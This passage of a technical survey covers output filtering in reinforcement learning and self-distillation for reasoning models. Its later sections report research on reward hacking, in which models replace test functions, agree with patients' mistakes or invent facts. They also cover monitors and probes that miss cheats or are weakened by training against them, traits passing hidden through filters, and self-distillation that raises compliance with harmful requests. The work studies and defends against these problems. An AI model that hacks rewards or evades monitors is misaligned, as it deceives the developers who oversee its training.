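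The rule cuts short only about 0.5% of responses, yet the policy's entropy fell rapidly. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new line of reasoning, became nearly deterministic. GRPO's advantage formula may explain how so few cuts could have this effect. If all 32 answers in a group are correct but one is cut short and scores 0, that answer's advantage is −5.57 and each of the others gets +0.18. Without the cut, all the advantages would be zero. As the model improves, more groups are entirely correct, so the shortened answers supply a growing share of the training signal.

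This is evidence about penalizing outputs, not dropping them. If the trainer had dropped the long answer, the other 31 answers would have had equal rewards and the group would have produced no update. Giving truncated answers zero reward is much closer to what Wu and colleagues tested.

Accuracy could still improve despite the fall in entropy. When trained with a penalty that slows changes to the tokens most responsible for the fall, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024, while its average answer shrank from 15,498 to 5,151 tokens. With a stricter length limit during training, a 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 72.4% to 65.3%. All these scores measure single attempts, so they don't show whether the models lost solutions they would previously have found in many attempts.

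The damage from a length limit may also depend on how good the model already is. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a small reasoning model, reports that an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter version benefited from starting with a short limit and raising it in stages. With the three-billion-parameter version, heavy truncation early in training weakened long reasoning, and raising the limit later did not fully restore it. The researchers suspect that the newer model started with fewer faulty reasoning habits, so truncation mostly cut off good attempts. That possibility gives developers a reason to recheck a length filter after the starting model improves.

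### Lost diversity without a filter

A model can also lose variety when training filters nothing out. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt contains one of the student's own correct attempts as a demonstration. The teacher scores all the student's attempts, right and wrong, and all contribute to the update.

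The bias comes from the demonstration. If π₀ is the base model, y an attempt and d a demonstration, the optimal student is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp( E[ log( π₀(y|x,d) / π₀(y|x) ) ] / (1 + β) )

where the average is over demonstrations and β is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the base model. The logarithm measures how much more likely the attempt becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. Attempts that resemble the usual demonstration therefore gain the most.

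Suppose the base model always solves a problem correctly, using method A 75% of the time and method B 25%. After a demonstration of A, it uses A 90% of the time. After a demonstration of B, it uses each method half the time. Because the demonstrations are its own correct attempts, 75% of them show A. With β = 0, the odds of A over B rise from 3 to 1 to

9^0.75 × 1^0.25 = 5.2 to 1

An exact correctness filter would have left the odds at 3 to 1. Showing the teacher A and B equally often would also have left them there in this example, since 9^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 3. There is no filter to loosen, so the remedy is to change the demonstrations.

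Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this on a task where a 1.7-billion-parameter model finds paths through a graph. During training, some routes to the target had 11 nodes and others had 15, so the model could succeed by learning only the short ones. The self-distilled model did well on single attempts, but extra attempts rarely solved new problems. It also failed completely on a test set in which the researchers had broken some of the routes, while GRPO-trained models could partly solve that set.

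On four sets of science questions, self-distillation again had better single-attempt accuracy than GRPO and a flatter pass@k curve. This evidence is weaker because the questions are multiple-choice. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts, so a steep curve can partly reflect guessing.

### What wrong answers can teach

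Training only on correct answers often works well. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that RAFT, a simple method of this kind, was competitive with GRPO and PPO. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts whose answers are all wrong. Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, also discards prompts whose answers are all right, and keeps training stable with less drift from the starting model.

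*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues for learning from wrong answers. A simple calculation shows one way this could preserve variety. Suppose a model produces a particular wrong solution 60% of the time, a common correct one 30% and a rare correct one 10%. We can treat each solution as a single choice and take one gradient step of size 1 on their raw scores.

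| Update | Wrong | Common correct | Rare correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Penalise the wrong solution | 43.8% | 44.1% | 12.0% |
| Reinforce the common correct solution | 32.2% | 59.0% | 8.8% |

Reinforcement lowers the probability of the wrong solution more than the penalty does, but it also lowers the probability of the rare correct one. The penalty makes both correct solutions more likely. However, it shifts probability toward answers that were already likely, and on a prompt the model never solves, those are mostly other wrong answers. This would fit the finding of Xiong and colleagues that prompts for which the model gives no correct answer are better left out.

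In distillation, a wrong attempt also comes with the teacher's corrections. In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model by self-distillation, with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt. With one attempt per problem, the model averaged 36.3% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on every attempt and 35.7% when trained only on correct ones. Sampling eight attempts per problem and keeping the correct ones raised the average to 36.7%, but took 42.9 hours, compared with about 4.3 hours for unfiltered training.

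The same researchers also held the total number of samples constant. On an eight-billion-parameter model, sampling four attempts per problem and keeping the correct ones raised average accuracy from 47.2% to 49.5% but lowered average pass@16 from 72.5% to 69.5%. This would be expected if filtering made the model more reliable but less exploratory. However, sampling four attempts per problem also meant training on fewer problems, which could have lowered pass@16 by itself. The smaller model did not show the pattern consistently, as its pass@16 fell from 61.6% to 59.2% with four attempts per problem but rose to 62.9% with eight.

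Wrong answers may even be worth imitating. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) collected 1,833 programming problems that a four-billion-parameter model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They had the model generate a tree of possible approaches to each problem, pick four different paths through it, and write a full solution for each path. They then fine-tuned the model on either the correct or the wrong solutions and tested it on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks.

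| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 4 independent attempts | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct solutions from 64 independent attempts, more random sampling | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| Wrong solutions from 4 planned approaches | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Correct solutions from 4 planned approaches | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |

A wrong program can still use a suitable algorithm and fail on one edge case, so imitating it could teach the model to try that algorithm. But the sizes of the training sets probably explain part of the result. Four approaches to each of 1,833 problems give 7,332 attempts. The model solved only 155 of the problems, so at most 620 attempts were correct, and the set of wrong solutions was probably more than ten times as large as the set of correct ones.

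The researchers did match the sizes on a second task, planning the next passage of a story, and the advantage was much smaller. They counted a plan as successful if it made the real passage at least 10% more predictable. After training on the worst of the varied plans, the model produced a successful plan within eight attempts for 7.5% of passages. The success rate was 6.8% after training on good but independently sampled plans, and 10.6% after training on good varied plans.

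A correctness filter did little harm in an experiment by Fithian and colleagues, where the attempts were deliberately varied. They trained a model on five different solutions per problem, first on all of them and then only on those that passed the tests. The filter removed 33%, 38% and 72% of the solutions on three programming benchmarks. Pass@100 changed by +0.1, −0.6 and +3.2 points, and accuracy on a single attempt rose by between 1.1 and 2.0 points. The result doesn't show that filters based on length, repetition or likelihood are harmless, because those filters can reject a correct program that looks unusual, while a test suite would accept it.

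### A separate model for exploration

The obvious way to encourage new approaches is to reward novelty, but the model may then get worse at things the reward doesn't measure. In Exploration-Distillation, Punjwani and Goldblum therefore reward only the explorer for novelty. For each attempt, it receives

reward = C + λ × novelty × 1(correct) + length penalty

where C is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ is usually 0.5. To measure novelty, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network from the explorer's internal activations. Its predictions improve on familiar kinds of solution, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one.

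Only correct answers earn the bonus. When wrong answers could earn it too, training became unstable because the explorer could raise its reward by producing novel nonsense. The method therefore encourages unusual correct answers, but not wrong answers that contain a sound idea.

After fine-tuning on the solutions that pass the three-part filter, the student trains with DAPO and is rewarded only for correctness. In the main comparison, DAPO alone ran for 300 reinforcement learning steps, while Exploration-Distillation used 200 for the explorer and 100 for the student. Each pair of numbers below gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by pass@64.

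| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO, 300 steps | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, 1,200 steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
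| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

On all three models, one round beat DAPO trained for four times as many steps. Giving the novelty bonus directly to the main model made it score slightly lower on both measures than ordinary DAPO, and lower on general tests than the untrained model.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from novelty. The student also benefits from a stage of fine-tuning on filtered solutions, and it trains with a lower learning rate than the DAPO baseline. An explorer with λ = 0 would isolate the effect of the bonus, but Punjwani and Goldblum list values from 0.25 to 2.

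Pushing the explorer toward more novelty can reduce the variety of the student's answers. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the explorer's distinct final answers per AIME 2024 problem from 12.6 to 23.6, but the student's fell from 9.9 to 7.9, below DAPO's 8.5. Each problem has only one right answer, so most of the explorer's additional distinct answers were wrong.

The main drawback is that two thirds of the reinforcement learning steps train a model that nobody will use. Fine-tuning the student adds some computation outside the matched budget. Several explorers can run in parallel, but at this budget the gains levelled off after three explorers and four rounds. The experiments cover only mathematics and models of up to four billion parameters.

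### Asking for different strategies

Asking the original model for different approaches takes less compute. With four attempts per problem, the tree method of Gurung and colleagues solved 155 of the 1,833 hard problems, while independent sampling solved 42. They estimate that independent sampling would need about 26 attempts per problem to match the tree method, even with more randomness.

A simpler version, which prompts for a list of approaches with estimated probabilities, gave a higher pass@64 of 17.5% after training. With a longer output limit, it reached 22.8%, compared with 13.4% for training on independent solutions from a teacher with 235 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning reached a pass@64 of 18.0% when it started from the tree-trained model, compared with 10.9% from the model trained on independent samples. On a second model, Nemotron, the starting point affected how fast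 reinforcement learning progressed but had little effect on the final result.

Fithian and colleagues show the model its earlier solutions and ask for a different one. They then delete the earlier ones from the training examples, so the model learns to produce varied solutions without being asked. On HumanEval+, pass@100 rose from 85.1% to 96.0%. Training on independently sampled solutions raised it by only 0.7 points.

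Both methods require more computation during generation. The planning methods add a model call for each problem, which Gurung and colleagues don't count in their sampling budgets. The sequential method can't generate a problem's solutions in parallel, and its prompts get longer with each solution. It also lowered single-attempt accuracy by about two points on two benchmarks, and from 35.7% to 29.3% on DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. Across nine models, those with the least varied solutions gained the most and some that were already varied lost coverage, so a developer can measure how much a model's correct solutions differ before deciding whether to use the method.

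### Repairing attempts

Jiang and colleagues argue that token-by-token guidance is poorly suited to repair, which turns a failed attempt into a usable one. Suppose a student makes a wrong substitution halfway through a proof. The teacher may favour the word "wait" at the next position, but the student's text has already continued with the mistake. The teacher can favour "wait" again at the following position, but it never produces the rest of the correction.

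The TRD method has the teacher rewrite the whole attempt, then trains the student on the rewritten version. In self-distillation with the eight-billion-parameter model, rewriting raised the share of correct training attempts from 65.8% to 81.4% and cut their median length from about 7,700 tokens to 880. The trained model averaged 50.1% on single attempts and 76.5% on pass@16, compared with 49.5% and 71.9% for the best correctness filter at the same sampling budget. Rewriting therefore improved on filtering mostly when the model had many attempts.

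Each repair requires another generation. With a separate teacher, training a four-billion-parameter student took 9 hours instead of 5 hours and 20 minutes. The eight-billion-parameter self-distillation run took slightly less total time than ordinary self-distillation, because the shorter training texts saved more time than the extra generation added.

Repair can also remove the exploration it is meant to preserve. A teacher that has a reference solution is instructed to make its rewrite "consistent with the reference solution", so it could turn an unusual but correct attempt into the standard method. A separate teacher has no reference solution and is instructed to preserve the original reasoning path, so this risk is lower. Nearly a fifth of the rewritten attempts were still wrong, and the student trained on those too.

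### Soft weights and unfamiliar answers

Instead of accepting or rejecting an output, a trainer can give it a weight between 0 and 1. VibeThinker-3B's reinforcement learning weights the advantages for each prompt by

w = exp(−γ × D(p, 0.5))

where p is the share of correct attempts, D measures its distance from 0.5, and γ sets the strength of the effect. If D is the KL divergence and γ = 1, a prompt with one success in eight gets a weight of 0.73, so the rare success still counts. A prompt with seven successes gets the same weight. F-GRPO's weights treat these cases differently, giving the hard prompt 0.875 and the easy one 0.125 when its strength setting is 1.

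Soft weights reduce the harm from misjudging an output, but the model still learns a little from every bad output, and the weighting adds another setting to tune.

A filter can also be designed to favour unfamiliar answers. In a later stage of training VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues collect solutions from specialised versions of the model and discard the incorrect ones. They score the rest with FiRe-OPD's formula, but reverse the sign and use the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, so the solutions the student is least likely to write score highest. They favour solutions with middle-to-high scores because the student has more to learn from correct text it would not have written. A system could sensibly combine this rule with FiRe-OPD's, although the two seem opposed, since FiRe-OPD did best when it dropped the 20% of attempts least likely under the teacher. FiRe-OPD's filter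 checks whether the teacher can guide text the student wrote, while VibeThinker-3B's checks whether the student already knows text the teacher wrote.

A high score can also come from a formatting error. One token with a probability of one in a million adds 0.28 to the score of a 50-token solution, but only 0.003 to the score of a 5,000-token solution. Xu and colleagues therefore compare solutions of similar length, leave very short ones out of the ranking and remove extreme scores. These safeguards can also reject the most original solutions. The selection also needs a reliable verifier and an extra scoring pass. VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, but that result reflects the entire training process, so it doesn't show how much this selection rule contributed.

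### Measuring false rejections

The most direct check is to examine a random sample of rejected outputs with a slower, more careful test. Suppose a filter accepts 6,000 attempts, of which 5,400 are good, and rejects 10,000. A team examines 400 of the rejects and finds that 24, or 6%, are good. At that rate, the 10,000 rejects include about 600 good attempts, with a 95% interval of roughly 370 to 830. The filter therefore lost about 10% of all the good attempts, even though only about 6% of its rejections were mistakes.

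The team should also sort the 24 attempts by method. If most of them use an approach that hardly appears in the accepted set, the filter is removing exploration. If they use the same methods as the accepted attempts, the filter is mainly reducing the number of examples.

Training on a good answer doesn't necessarily improve the model, so the next step is to test this by training on some of the rejected attempts. The team can add a random 5% of them in one run and the same number of accepted attempts in another, then compare the results. The selection should be random because hand-picked rejects would make the filter look worse than it is. The team should run the test on a copy of the model, because in *Survive or Collapse* a 5% leak introduced partway through training was associated with much lower accuracy.

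The team can save truncated attempts and let a random sample continue under a much higher limit. If 50 of 200 then reach a correct answer, the original limit is cutting off successes in about a quarter of the attempts it truncates. If nearly all keep looping, raising the limit would waste computation. The ESPO paper uses a similar check to count the successes that its early stopping rule would have cut off.

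Finally, the team can compare pass@k on hard problems for models trained with and without the filter. From n attempts of which c are correct, the standard estimate, which Punjwani and Goldblum also use, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Two successes in 64 attempts give a pass@8 of 23.6%.

When trained models are tested on problems the base model failed, the base model needs a fresh set of attempts too. Jiang and colleagues tested two trained models on 23 competition problems that their base model had failed 16 times. In 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with TRD solved nine and the one trained with ordinary self-distillation solved five. But if the base model had a 3% chance of solving each problem per attempt, it would solve about nine in another 16 attempts without any training. Comparing the two trained models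 with each other avoids this problem, though a difference of four problems is small.

Token entropy is a poor substitute for these tests. A model can raise its entropy by rewording one solution, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that entropy did not reflect how many problems extra attempts solved or how many strategies the model used. Fithian and colleagues measure the variety of correct programs by comparing their syntax trees, which ignores changes such as new variable names. By that measure, raising the sampling temperature never made the original model as varied as their trained model, even where it recovered much of the trained model's gain in pass@100.

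## Filtering out unsafe behaviour

A filter against misconduct often has to remove outputs with high scores, unlike a quality filter, which mostly removes outputs that would have scored badly anyway. This is because a model that cheats on a test can earn the same reward as one that solves the problem. Developers look for misconduct with a monitor, which is a program or model that flags suspicious outputs. They can then drop a flagged trajectory from the reward update, which is called screening, or penalize it by lowering its reward.

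Suppose a coding task pays 0.5 for a program that runs and another 3 for passing the tests. In a group of four attempts, two are honest but wrong, and two cheat and pass. The monitor flags only one of the cheats. Under GRPO, the advantages are:

| Attempt | No monitor | Screening | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cheat | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Unflagged cheat | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| Each honest wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.58 |

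Only the penalty discourages the flagged cheat. Both methods reinforce the unflagged cheat more than training without a monitor would, and the penalty reinforces it more than the other method does.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They built three tasks with flawed rewards:

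- In a coding task with the rewards above, the model can replace the function that tests its program.
- In a medical chat, an answer that matches a physician's earns 1, but a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's own mistaken suggestion still earns 0.5.
- In a biography task, detail counts double, so the model can gain by inventing facts.

The researchers trained with GRPO, sampling 16 attempts at each of 16 prompts per step, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Their monitors were judge models, which read the response, and probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. For screening, they excluded flagged attempts from the group's reward mean and standard deviation and set the reward-based loss on those attempts to zero. The term that limits drift from the original model still applied to the flagged attempts.

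In the coding task, most runs still learned to cheat when the researchers penalised attempts flagged by a standard probe or judge. Screening with either monitor did not reliably prevent cheating. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating, but when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the model stopped trying to solve the problems in 40% of runs.

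The researchers then improved the monitoring for the other two tasks. They lowered the flagging threshold, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either screened with a probe or penalized with a more capable judge. The table compares the results with unmonitored training.

| Task | Method | Change in reward hacking | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe, screening | −22.4 points | 1.2 points lower |
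| Medical chat | Judge, penalty | −23.2 points | No loss |
| Biography | Probe, screening | −9 points | 11% of claims correct, as without a monitor |
| Biography | Judge, penalty | −86.2 points | 32% of claims correct, up from 11% |

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of screening, because the two methods used different monitors. In the biography task, the probe did slightly better with a penalty than with screening. Its main weakness was detecting only about 30% of the invented biographies that emerged in training.

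Success in medical chat required a filter that rejected answers very readily. On validation data, the probe flagged 75% of the answers that gave in to the patient's mistake, but also 48% of the others. False rejections on this scale could remove a lot of useful exploration, although they did little harm to measured performance here.

### Why perfect screening failed

Wong and colleagues also screened the coding task with perfect labels, removing every attempt that counted as a hack. The model still learned to hack in four of the ten runs. This method had looked safer in their preliminary 2025 runs, where hacking was only 0.9% after screening, but those runs used three seeds and half as many training steps.

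The labels were correct, but they covered only successful cheating. An attempt counted as a hack if it replaced the test function, passed its own test and failed the real one. An attempt that replaced the test function still counted as acceptable if it passed the real test or failed its own.

This definition can make replacing the test look more useful than it is. Suppose the model solves 30% of problems whether or not it replaces the test. Of 100 attempts that replace it, 30 solve the problem, 60 are successful hacks and 10 fail even their own test. The filter removes the 60 hacks, so 30 of the remaining 40 attempts, or 75%, earn full reward. Attempts that leave the test alone earn full reward only 30% of the time. The update therefore favours replacing the test, even though the filter has removed every successful hack.

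A penalty of 3 would avoid this bias. The 60 hacks would stay in the group with a reward of 0.5, the same as an ordinary wrong answer, and both kinds of attempt would earn full reward 30% of the time. Like removing truncated attempts from both the policy update and the baseline, screening improves the average reward of the remaining attempts but doesn't directly discourage the behaviour it removes.

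### Groups with few attempts left

Screening also shrinks the groups that GRPO uses for comparison. As with masking truncated attempts, the attempts left in a smaller group are more likely to have identical rewards, in which case the group provides no signal. If only one attempt remains, its advantage is always zero because its reward is the group average. Wong and colleagues warn that heavy screening sharply increases the number of groups without a signal, which effectively shrinks the batch.

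As cheating spreads, the cheats the monitor misses make up more of the batch, just as more of the tasks that pass an imperfect filter are invalid when more of the proposed tasks are invalid. If 90% of attempts are cheats and the monitor detects 90% of those, cheats make up 47% of what remains, even if the monitor never flags an honest attempt.

A penalty doesn't shrink the groups, but it still has to make cheating less rewarding than honest work. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a successful cheat in the coding task earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. If the policy solves a share s of problems honestly, and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns

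0.5 + 3s − 0.3 = 0.2 + 3s

Honest work therefore earns more reward on average than cheating only if the policy solves more than 20% of the problems. This may help explain why easier problems were useful. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs learned to cheat on a set where the starting model solved 49% of problems, compared with all runs on a set where it solved 20%.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, but real monitors make systematic mistakes, and training against a monitor can weaken it. In one run with a penalty, Wong and colleagues saw no cheating, yet the probe's detection rate on a separate set of known hacks fell from 89% to 48%. Someone checking only the outputs would have thought the method had worked. Screening with a probe did not cause the internal changes that weakened the probe, so the researchers recommend using probes for screening, even though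 screening did poorly at stopping cheating.

Penalties can also discourage honest work. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains detectors for cheating in code, reports that two detectors gave 17% and 9% of honest, passing programs a suspicion score above 0.5. Compared with a text-based penalty, a penalty based on the paper's own detector reduced cheating from 5.6% to 2.2% of passing attempts and raised honest passes from 23.8% to 28.2% of all attempts.

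Developers can combine the two methods. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a rule that masks flagged tokens when an attempt has a positive advantage and penalises them more strongly when the advantage is negative. A flagged step in a successful attempt therefore gets no credit, but the rest of the attempt can still be reinforced.

### Confining cheats to removable parameters

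Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested screening and penalties with monitors that always missed certain kinds of cheating. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks. Both methods nearly eliminated the cheating the monitors could detect, but the model still cheated in the ways the monitors missed.

An alternative called GRAFT lets the model learn from flagged attempts but confines what it learns from them. GRAFT adds two sets of parameters to the model. Flagged attempts update only the first set, which the developers delete after training, while ordinary attempts update both. On an arithmetic task with an eight-billion-parameter model, the cheating rate fell from 4.7% before training to 1.6% with GRAFT, and the share of problems solved rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. With a penalty instead, the model cheated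 in about 26% of attempts, using a method the monitor could not detect.

GRAFT may remove useful skills along with the parameters it deletes, and it often performed worse than penalties on the intended task. It also fails if what the removable parameters learn from detected cheats does not carry over to undetected ones.

Ward and colleagues also tested an ideal filter when fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding attempts, half of which involved cheating. A filter that recognised only a fifth of the cheats would still leave cheating in 44% of the training data. The ideal filter removed them all, but the resulting model still cheated on about 30% of tasks when a prompt told it to, roughly as often as before training. GRAFT reduced this to zero on 99 test tasks, though the researchers trained only one model per method. Removing bad examples can therefore leave an existing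 tendency intact, although refusing an explicit instruction to cheat may not always be desirable.

### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

An honest answer can also reflect the conditions under which the model wrote it. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which counted as a hack. When a system prompt encouraged hacks, 28% of the model's answers were hacks.

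The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones, then removed any remaining hacks with a judge model and manual checks. This left 146 training examples. They fine-tuned the model on these examples in two ways and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model hacked less than before when the examples included the prompt that encouraged hacking, but it hacked more when the researchers deleted that prompt, even though every training answer was honest.

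The explanation they favoured is that the model learned from the reasoning before each answer. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. Without the original prompt, the training examples taught the model to think about these things unasked. Other explanations are possible:

- The answers might contain a hidden signal that affects only closely related models. However, training on the same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates, it reduced hacking, but by less than when the prompt was kept. A signal specific to GPT-4o-mini therefore cannot explain the whole effect.
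- The filter might have favoured problems that are hard to hack, where talk of hacking seldom leads to a hack. Sampling ten answers per problem reduces this bias but may not remove it.
- Some hacks might have passed the filter. The judge had missed two or three, which the researchers removed by hand, but the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

Training on the programs without their reasoning would help separate these explanations. Hacking fell when the prompt stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering for honest answers normally backfires. The risk comes from generating answers in one context and training on them in another. Self-distillation does this by design, because the teacher's context contains information that the student's does not.

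### Traits that pass through a content filter

Research on subliminal learning gives a clearer example of a trait that a filter cannot detect. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers instruct a model to love cats, for example, and then have it write sequences of numbers. A filter removes every output that refers to the trait. A second copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, and the researchers test whether it has acquired the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits transfer most consistently when both models come from the same original, as they do in self-training.

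It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models and found that they faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. These results suggest that hidden traits don't always build up when a model trains on its own outputs.

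### Progressive misalignment

Unsafe behaviour can build up over repeated rounds of self-distillation. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) started with two 14-billion-parameter models and 20 harmful requests. Both models initially refused the requests or gave answers that the researchers judged safe. The teacher saw a harmless extra message, such as "Excellent", and the student learned to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that message. The updated student became the next teacher.

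The researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. When the teacher wrote the training answers, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. When the student wrote them, compliance reached 47% to 57% with the same message. Scores in mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so a check on general ability would not have revealed the change. The compliance figures are the worst case in each setting, because the researchers selected the training stage with the highest harmfulness scores on validation questions.

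The researchers used no safety filter during this process. They checked the initial answers, but each later round trained on whatever the current model wrote. They excluded models from the results if more than 5% of their answers were degenerate, but this was a check on quality, not safety. The experiment shows that a safe first round does not guarantee safe later rounds, so a filter needs to check the outputs of every round. It doesn't show that a safety filter would have failed, since none was used.

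Some evidence suggests that such a filter can help. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a frozen copy of a model writes safe responses to harmful requests, an outside safety classifier filters them, and the model trains on those that pass. Safety improved substantially with little loss of reasoning ability. However, the method generates its data only once, and the quality of that data depends on the classifier.

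Checking every output might still not be enough for distillation. Suppose the student begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, and the extra message multiplies the teacher's odds of "Sure" by 1.5. In the first round, 20 sampled answers would all be refusals about 82% of the time, so a filter would usually find nothing to reject. But the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every first token, including those it did not sample, so training on a refusal would still raise the probability of "Sure" to about 1.5%. If the same thing happened in every round, the probability would reach 37% after ten rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same refusals would make "Sure" less likely.

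The researchers' control experiments fit this account. Compliance did not rise when they fine-tuned the models on the initial safe answers, or when they kept the original teacher throughout. The models' probabilities also changed most at the first few tokens of an answer. However, the real process must be more complicated than the example, because adding the extra messages to the original models' prompts did not increase compliance.

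Experiments with harmless prompts are more worrying for output filters, since a safety filter would usually let answers to harmless questions through. The researchers used gradients to select the harmless prompts most likely to increase compliance with harmful requests. Training only on the teacher's answers to these prompts raised compliance to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. The selection relied on a model that had already become unsafe, so this was a deliberate search for bad cases. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause misalignment in the researchers' early tests.

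Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried the reverse, training only on the 20 harmless prompts that their method rated least risky. Qwen3's compliance fell slightly, from 31% to 28% when the teacher wrote the answers and to 23% when the student did. Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 55% with the teacher's answers and to 47% with the student's, so selecting prompts for safety did not reliably prevent an increase.
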